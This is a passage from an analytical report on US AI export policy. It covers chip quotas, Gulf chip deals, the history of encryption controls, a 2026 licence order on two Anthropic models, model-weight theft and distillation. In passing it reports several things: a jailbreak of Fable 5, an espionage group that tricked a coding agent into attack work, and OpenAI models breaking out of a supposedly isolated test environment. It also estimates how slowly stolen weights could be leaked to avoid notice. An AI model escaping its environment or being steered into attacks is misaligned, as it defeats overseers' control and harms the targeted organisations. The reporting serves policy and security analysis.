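Data-centre operators could get many more chips if they accepted conditions. A company based in the United States or another top-group country could apply for "universal" approval, which would let it build in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in top-group countries and put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company based in a middle-group country could apply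 for "national" approval and buy the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Both approvals came with rules on security and on who could use the chips. The Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of some model weights.

The limits would have restrained partners as well as China. Countries in the middle group could have built enough capacity to serve their own users, but the largest training clusters would have stayed in the United States and its closest allies.

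Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS complained that the rule "stifled American innovation" and created tension with countries it had relegated to "second-tier" status (Swanson, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*, 2025). BIS formally repealed it only in November 2026, as part of the remote access rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). BIS notes in that document that it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows whether the quotas would have worked.

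### The Gulf agreements

The new approach began during President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, when he and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. The Abu Dhabi company G42 is leading construction. The first major part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate with Nvidia chips, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

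Reuters reported that month that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The first approvals were much smaller, with the United States authorising the UAE and Saudi Arabia in November 2025 to buy up to 35,000 chips each (The Wall Street Journal, *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*, 2026). Earlier talks with the UAE had stalled over its promised investments in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. The Gulf licences reportedly required buyers to spend as much on AI infrastructure in the United States as they spent at home.

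Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes an attempt in early 2026 to turn this kind of bargain into a general rule. The draft would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required larger buyers to accept American inspections. Anyone planning a cluster of 200,000 or more in one country would have needed an agreement between governments and had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department soon withdrew the draft, so the government still negotiates the largest deals one by one.

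The UAE has received the most favourable terms. On 10 July 2026 the United States dropped the licence requirement for its government and for approved companies, including G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon and xAI, as Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported. Qatar then obtained the largest single authorisation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks, with BIS monitoring compliance. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that American agencies now use for AI under an executive order.)

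| Partner | Quantity | Main recipients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 35,000 chips, approved in 2025; no licence needed by approved buyers since July 2026 | G42 and American companies | The Wall Street Journal; Freifeld |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips, approved in 2025 | Humain, a state-owned AI company | The Wall Street Journal |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | 100,000 for the state company QAI, 200,000 for American operators | U.S. Department of Commerce |
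| Israel | More than 200,000 chips by 2030, planned by Nvidia | Nvidia's partners | The Wall Street Journal |

These quantities are ceilings or plans, and deliveries have lagged well behind them. The UAE's embassy in Washington announced around May 2026 that a first batch of chips had arrived, without giving a number, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. Khazna, which is building the campus, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and expected to hand over capacity by the end of the year, its chief commercial officer said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the planned campus, as due in 2026.

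War has made the rest less certain. Drone attacks hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Iran named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE now plans a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one campus. Chips abroad are therefore exposed to dangers they would not face in Texas.

The Trump administration's terms are not always more generous than Biden's. A B300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 54,000, so if QAI bought only B300s, its 100,000 chips would equal roughly 340,000 H100s by that official measure. The Diffusion Rule would have let a company with national approval buy almost as many, a year sooner. Companies could have applied for that approval under published criteria, whereas QAI's allocation depended on a deal between two governments.

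### Exporting complete systems

Buyers of chips can still choose other companies' models and software. The American AI Exports Program, created under a July 2025 executive order, tries to sell all three together. Groups of companies submit packages containing hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that foreign companies can join unless they are located in China or are Chinese-owned or Chinese-controlled. A package normally meets the American-content requirement if at least 51 percent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. Applicants must name a target market and the foreign competition there, and their case is stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

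The International Trade Administration (2026), part of the Commerce Department, received 78 applications. In November 2026 the department selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). American diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the companies get faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing. Selection does not guarantee sales. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reported that a second phase, which opened on 30 November, lets companies seek support for single deals without offering every layer. This should make the programme easier to use, but it weakens the link between selling chips and selling models.

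Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. This matters for restraint because a federal endorsement takes nothing away from Alibaba if a ministry was already going to buy Microsoft's cloud services. The number of packages or chips sold is therefore weak evidence of the effect on China unless we also know what the buyers would otherwise have chosen.

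### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, which covers the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and models. It had 13 members by April 2026, and SunStar's *Pax Silica and the Philippines* lists Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE among them. It grew to 24 members in June, and 35 countries endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that the State Department started a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies.

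Pax Silica's members sign a declaration that does not appear to bind them as a treaty would. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* lists reducing "coercive dependencies" among its aims and links the initiative to American concern that a few countries, including China, control important minerals and factories. Much of this is defensive. For example, a new nickel refinery in the Philippines would make it harder for China to restrict American supplies but would not slow Chinese AI development. Pax Silica could restrain China more directly if its members also aligned their export controls, as CoCom's members did, but a general declaration does not require them to.

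### A counterweight or a captured customer

Supplying chips to a partner state could restrain China in two ways. The partner might build models good enough to compete with Chinese ones for users, researchers and revenue. Or it might become a captive customer for American technology, which would take business away from Chinese suppliers. A captive customer can own an enormous data centre without being able to train a competitive model, but supporters of the chip deals often treat the second result as if it were the first.

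Most of the planned Gulf capacity will serve American companies. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE, which it projects will have the equivalent of about 2 million H100s when complete. That is around 70 percent of ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate for all Chinese companies. American operators will run two thirds of Qatar's chips. If these projects succeed, they will use Gulf money and electricity to widen the American lead over China, without adding another independent developer to the frontier.

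Winning chip customers away from Huawei does little to restrain it at present. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so if it loses a buyer in Riyadh, it may simply sell the same chips in Shenzhen. Losing foreign buyers would hurt Huawei more once it had chips to spare, because foreign sales would help pay for research and encourage programmers abroad to learn its software. An early American sale could still keep a customer from Huawei then, if switching suppliers had become expensive. Alibaba and other Chinese firms can already sell cloud services abroad, so they have foreign sales to lose now, though the chip shortage limits them too.

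### What partners have built

The UAE has made the most sustained attempt in the Gulf to build its own models. In September 2023 its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which briefly led a popular ranking of open models but was weaker than GPT-4. The institute trained it on as many as 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, so the UAE could already train a large model without importing the chips.

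Two years later, Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a model for mathematical and scientific reasoning. They made it by further training Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. So the UAE was a captured customer for American hardware while it helped spread a Chinese model. The university then trained its own 70-billion-parameter base model, K2-V2, and used it for the next version of K2 Think. This made the UAE less dependent on Alibaba but did not give it a frontier model.

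Other partners have made similar choices. Most of Saudi Arabia's first ALLaM models, designed for Arabic, started from Meta's Llama 2. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a Qwen-based version of its South-East Asian model, after using American models for earlier versions. South Korea's government, by contrast, dropped the internet company Naver from a competition to build national models in January 2026 because Naver's entry reused a trained component of Qwen.

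By early 2026, partner states were buying American chips but had not become counterweights to China in model-building. Adapting Qwen to Arabic or Malay makes it more useful in markets where Alibaba wants influence. The record mostly predates the large chip deliveries, so better models may follow. But Japan, Germany and Britain could buy chips freely throughout this period, and their companies' models had not matched the best Chinese ones either. These countries lacked China's large pool of AI researchers and companies willing to spend heavily on training. The Gulf states have even fewer researchers, so more chips would help them but probably not enough to produce a frontier developer.

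Washington may prefer that its partners remain dependent. A Gulf company able to compete with DeepSeek could also compete with OpenAI, and the United States would have little control over it. The Diffusion Rule's limits and the large American share of Qatar's chips are both consistent with that preference.

### What the partners want

The partner governments had their own reasons for signing these agreements, and restraining China was not the main one. The UAE wants an industry that can outlast oil, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Using that much power is easier to justify if the country gains skills and businesses of its own than if it only hosts American computers.

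The Philippine government hopes to move from exporting raw minerals to processing them and making chips. It has proposed a "technology corridor" with an AI computing site in Batangas and possibly a chip factory in Bulacan, according to The Philippine Star's *Pax Silica* (2026). The Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica* (2026) predicts jobs and technology transfer but questions reports that foreign staff in the planned zone might receive something like diplomatic immunity. It also argues that the country should keep its trade and diplomatic flexibility with China. A partner with these priorities has reason to accept American investment and then avoid complying with any request to cut off Chinese business.

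### Diversion, hedging and unreliable supply

Before 2025, fear that chips would end up in China prevented major exports to the Gulf. Large, known data centres are less suited to smuggling than small resellers and shell companies, and an operator caught diverting chips would risk losing future supplies. Counting servers does not show who rents them, so the Qatar deal also covers remote access. Under the UAE's licence exemption, by contrast, BIS no longer reviews each shipment to approved buyers and must rely more on checks after the chips arrive.

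Partners may also take American chips and keep working with China. G42 is the best evidence that Washington can limit this. The company sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. But the following year, G42 still used Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, for K2 Think. A supplier can make a buyer remove Chinese hardware, but keeping out Chinese open-weight models is much harder, especially when no American alternative is equally open and capable.

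Sudden changes in American policy give partners another reason to hedge. The Diffusion Rule put Singapore in its middle group in January 2025. Singapore joined Pax Silica less than a year later, and in November 2026 it became one of five countries whose buyers need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Data centres take years to build, so a government planning one cannot be sure which rules will apply when the chips are ready. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using Huawei's chips, though her office withdrew the statement the next day.

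The usual reply is that Huawei has too few chips to offer a serious alternative. BIS also warned, when it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export controls. These obstacles may keep partners buying American chips for a few years, even if they resent Washington's behaviour. They would be much less effective if Huawei made enough chips to supply foreign buyers, and governments that had been through several policy reversals would then have good reason to want a second supplier.

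## Export controls on encryption software and frontier AI models

Software is harder to withhold than chips because a copy can cross a border in seconds. The United States has still tried to control some software directly. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 2025 and 2026 it extended export controls to frontier AI models.

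American intelligence agencies supported the encryption controls because they wanted to keep reading foreign communications. With AI, officials worried mainly about what hostile users might do with a powerful model. Slowing rival developers was not the stated aim in either case, but a leader that withholds software to restrain rivals faces the same practical problems.

### Forty-bit keys

The American government classified encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. In 1992 it agreed to approve some mass-market software quickly if the keys were at most 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many.

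Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with the export version in eight days using his institute's computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

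By then the government had begun to let companies export software with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

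### PGP, printed code and the Bernstein case

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free strong-encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in June 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years over possible export violations, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction would not have recovered the copies already abroad.

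The controls also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export *Applied Cryptography*, a book containing encryption source code, but refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them. Banning the books would have directly conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of speech and publishing.

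The mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that the same protection applied to code in electronic form. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the following year that source code is speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system unconstitutionally made people ask permission before speaking. The court later withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

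### Why the encryption controls ended

Rules issued in January 2000 let companies export encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online after notifying the government. Restrictions on a few embargoed countries remained.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes the failure of export controls on encryption to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. According to the paper, the usual lesson is that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy almost for free. But PGP was available abroad from 1991, and the controls lasted almost nine more years. Free copying made them ineffective against anyone determined to get strong encryption, but did not by itself persuade the government to give them up.

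Court rulings only partly explain the 2000 rules. Bernstein won a case about source code, but the rules also allowed the export of finished products, which is what software companies wanted. The litigation probably did more to secure generous treatment for published source code.

Sales lost to foreign suppliers seem to have been the main reason the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The National Research Council had estimated in 1996 that the controls affected a market worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls, and that September the Clinton administration announced that it would relax them.

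The controls did have some effect while they lasted. Many people used whatever encryption came with their browser, so weak export versions probably delayed the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that more than a third of encrypted websites could still be tricked into using export-grade keys, which an attacker could break in about seven hours for roughly $100 of rented computing.

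Making a model inconvenient to get would not hold back a rival AI developer for long. Like the people who sought out PGP, and unlike those who kept their browser's default settings, a rival has the skill and motive to look for another copy.

### The control on model weights

Besides its better-known chip quotas, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights, as Mondaq reported. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the control initially covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. That is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Training at that scale would take 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips almost five months, running at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed.

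According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the rule also controlled certain model weights that developers had trained abroad on chips made with American technology, and further training by someone else did not remove the control. Companies from America and its close allies could still move their weights to most countries without a licence if they stored them securely.

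BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) exempted open-weight models, stating that its security provisions did not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code." The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the same assurance. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but not to publish them openly. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

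There were reasons to exempt published weights from the control. American export rules do not generally cover published information, and a ban on publishing weights would have invited a challenge like Bernstein's. That challenge might not have succeeded, because people cannot read billions of numerical weights the way they read source code. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, had recommended monitoring open models while preserving the option to restrict future ones. But the exemption made the control depend on developers choosing to keep their best models closed.

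The rule also did not restrict remote use of a model. Data-centre operators could let foreign customers send requests to a controlled model and receive its answers, because the weights stayed on the operators' machines. The government could have extended the restrictions to remote use later, but only if it imposed equivalent limits on computers in the United States.

A threshold based on training compute also weakens over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the earlier worked example, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model a year later with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. The government could have lowered the threshold, but each reduction would have covered more developers and more ordinary products.

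BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the controls mainly by the danger of misuse. It cited intelligence assessments that AI could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. It also cited a law that makes American technological leadership a matter of national security, so preserving a lead was part of the justification. The government never enforced either the control on weights or the chip quotas.

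### The June 2026 order

Seventeen months after the Diffusion Rule, the government controlled access to running models instead. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme.

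Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check each user's nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models remained available.

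Even a company with time to prepare would have found the order hard to follow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many firms build AI models into their products and internal tools. A foreign employee could therefore use a controlled model without an Anthropic account, and some systems switch automatically to the latest model.

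Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on the same day another developer limited the release of its new models to approved partners at the government's request, though it had received no such order.

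The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 was at first restored only to approved American organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new automated filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for joint research.

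### The government's reason and Anthropic's objections

Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter described a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg also saw the letter but reported that Lutnick had not explained why the restrictions were necessary (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Both accounts may describe the same passage. One of the regulations Lutnick relied on applies only where there is an unacceptable risk of military intelligence use, so he may have cited the legal test without giving evidence that it was met.

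The fear was reasonable. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers did not need to steal any weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the group deceived the model into treating the work as defensive testing, and that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

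A threat from Chinese and Russian intelligence does not obviously require a ban on every foreign user. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule in this way. The order affected customers in allied countries most, since Anthropic already refused to sell its services in China. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* discusses the order alongside chip controls meant to slow China's AI progress, but Lutnick did not give this as the order's purpose. An interruption of less than three weeks would hardly have delayed a rival developer.

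Anthropic objected first to the technical finding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed as minor and already known. The company later found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

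Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. If the tests were accurate, shutting down Fable 5 did not remove the capability that had alarmed officials, because anyone could still get it from a published Chinese model.

The company also warned that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It said that if officials made every developer withdraw a product over one narrow failure, new releases would stop across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

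Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", you should expect governments to believe you (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Girnus also recalled that the encryption controls had generally failed. Some critics suspected political retaliation, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

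The order's legal basis was also doubtful. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and that advice had covered software used over a network. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order before a court settled the question. Bernstein had claimed a right to publish his own code, whereas the main question in this case was whether letting someone use a company's computers counts as an export.

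### Published and hosted software

In 1991 anyone with a copy of PGP could run it on a home computer without Zimmermann's help. A hosted model runs on computers that its maker owns or rents, and customers receive only the model's answers. Anthropic could therefore cut off every customer within hours of Lutnick's letter. An order to Moonshot could not have cut off Kimi K2.7's users, because they had their own copies.

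Hosting also lets a developer change a model after release, as Anthropic did when it added the new filter. The developer can also watch for suspicious use. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign on its own service, and it could not have monitored the attackers or closed their accounts if they had been running an open-weight model on their own machines.

Hosting software avoids the copying problem, but controls on hosted software still face the pressure from foreign suppliers and lost sales that helped end the encryption controls. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny civilians the use of GPS, and the mere possibility helped persuade Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions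 of dollars on their own systems.

For most countries, as for the partner states that adapted Qwen, the most likely alternative to a leading American model is an open-weight one, often from China. The better these alternatives are, the less capability the United States can withhold. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on 41 recent software vulnerabilities. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in. The strongest closed models did so in about 20 cases, though with their usual safeguards switched off. Access to the leading American models was therefore still worth controlling because of their advanced hacking ability, even if the behaviour that prompted the June order was widely available.

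Repeated shutdowns would probably make American models less attractive long before other countries could match them. The government could reduce the damage by publishing its criteria in advance and exempting allies, but it did neither in June.

### Stealing the weights

A developer can switch off its own service but not a stolen copy of its model. In 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta could ask websites to take them down, but it could not delete the copies that people had already saved.

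A thief would also avoid many of the safeguards on a hosted model. Fable 5 relied partly on separate programs that checked requests and answers, and someone running the stolen weights could leave these out. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests would remain, but further training could weaken it. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, stealing the weights of Fable 5, the safer product, could give the thief most of what Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners.

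In May 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how someone might steal a frontier model. It identified 38 distinct methods, including bribing employees, breaking into data centres and exploiting unknown software flaws. RAND then defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
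|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting access to them and hardening every program that used them. It also called for better protection against insiders and for tests by outside experts. RAND judged that no developer could yet achieve level 5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Levels 4 and 5 matter most for restraint between states, because an intelligence service is the thief most likely to give the weights to a rival developer.

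The Diffusion Rule's security requirements resembled some of RAND's advice. Operators of approved foreign data centres would have had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave those machines. Any connection through which someone could extract the weights within six months would have needed especially tight restrictions.

Closed developers rarely reveal the size of their models, so Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, illustrates how quickly a model could be stolen. At one byte each, its weights would take about 37 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit connection. A thief who spread the copying over six months would need only about 180 kilobytes a second, which would be hard to notice among the answers that a popular model sends its users.

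These requirements would have applied from January 2026, but they lapsed with the rest of the rule, leaving protection largely to developers. Anthropic strengthened its security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights and required a second person to approve some kinds of access. These measures were meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind has tied its security targets to RAND's levels, but those targets do not show what protection is in place. No developer is publicly known to have reached level 5.

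Attackers have meanwhile become better equipped. Anthropic reported that a preview of Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Developers can use such models to repair their own systems, but an intelligence service with similar tools can look for the flaws they miss. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment it believed was isolated and reached another company's systems. The incident showed that a leading developer could be wrong about which of its machines were cut off from the outside, though it did not involve stolen weights.

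Stronger protection also conflicts with how developers work. Researchers need access to the weights for experiments, and Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service. Each extra copy of the weights, or person authorised to access them, gives a thief another opportunity. A single theft could let a well-equipped rival run a developer's best model, but a developer in a close race may still be reluctant to accept slower research and fewer sales for security that customers cannot see.

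## Distillation, or training on a leader's outputs

A rival that cannot steal a model's weights can still distil the model by buying its answers and training another model on them. Developers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Chinese developers have also distilled American models, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to train competing models.

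During 2026, American companies and officials accused most of China's leading developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If they are right, chip controls have restrained China less than its chip shortage would suggest, because Chinese developers gained some of the missing capability by training on answers they bought from American companies.

### How distillation works

The distiller first chooses questions that cover the skill it wants the student to learn, are hard enough that the student often fails, and preferably have answers a program can check. It then sends the questions to the teacher and saves the replies. In mathematics and programming, the most useful part of a reply is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer, because it shows the student every step. For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic give customers a summary of the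 reasoning instead of the full text.

The distiller then filters the replies, throwing out wrong answers, duplicates and garbled text, and trains the student on the rest. Training goes through each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. For a question x and a reply made up of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, training reduces the sum

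L = −Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gives a probability of one quarter adds 1.39 to the sum. Once the student gives it one half, it adds only 0.69. Developers who distil their own models can also use the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the tokens it did not write. Outsiders usually get only the text, which carries less information.

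Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described one such project in November 2024. According to a Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Their paper, *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), reports that the trained model beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students.

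The student had not outperformed its teacher, however. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey published the following month, identifies the teacher as o1-mini, which also beats o1-preview on AIME. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so a lead can be just one or two questions. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

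A teacher can also judge a student's attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training rewards the better ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to do the scoring. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so a student trained this way could in principle become better than its judge. It would also need far more computing power of its own, because it has to produce all the attempts.

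### What transfers and what still needs a large training run

For its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, to reason in two ways. Reinforcement learning alone, over more than 10,000 training steps, brought the model to 47 percent on the 2024 AIME. Training it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 brought it to 72.6 percent, not far below R1's 79.8 percent. The distilled model also solved 57 percent of one set of programming problems, compared with 40 percent for the model trained with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

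Far fewer examples can be enough if the distiller picks them well. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, with reasoning generated by a Google model, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on different selections of them. The model scored 37 percent on the AIME when trained on 1,000 random examples, and 50 percent when trained on 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on all 59,000 gave 53 percent, which is one more question correct than with the chosen 1,000.

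VentureBeat reported that this training run took 26 minutes and cost under $50. That figure excludes the cost of training the base model. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for a model of this size means about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The 26-minute run on 16 H100 chips used about 10^19, so training the base model took roughly 350,000 times as much computing. The short run made the model good at contest mathematics, probably because the earlier training had already taught it most of the mathematics it needed.

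Distillation transfers broad knowledge poorly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but further tests showed that the models had mostly picked up its style. They often got facts wrong and improved little on tasks that the examples did not cover. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding examples. Apple researchers found a related limit in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). Their models learned faster from a teacher model than from ordinary text, but ordinary training caught up given enough data and computing power.

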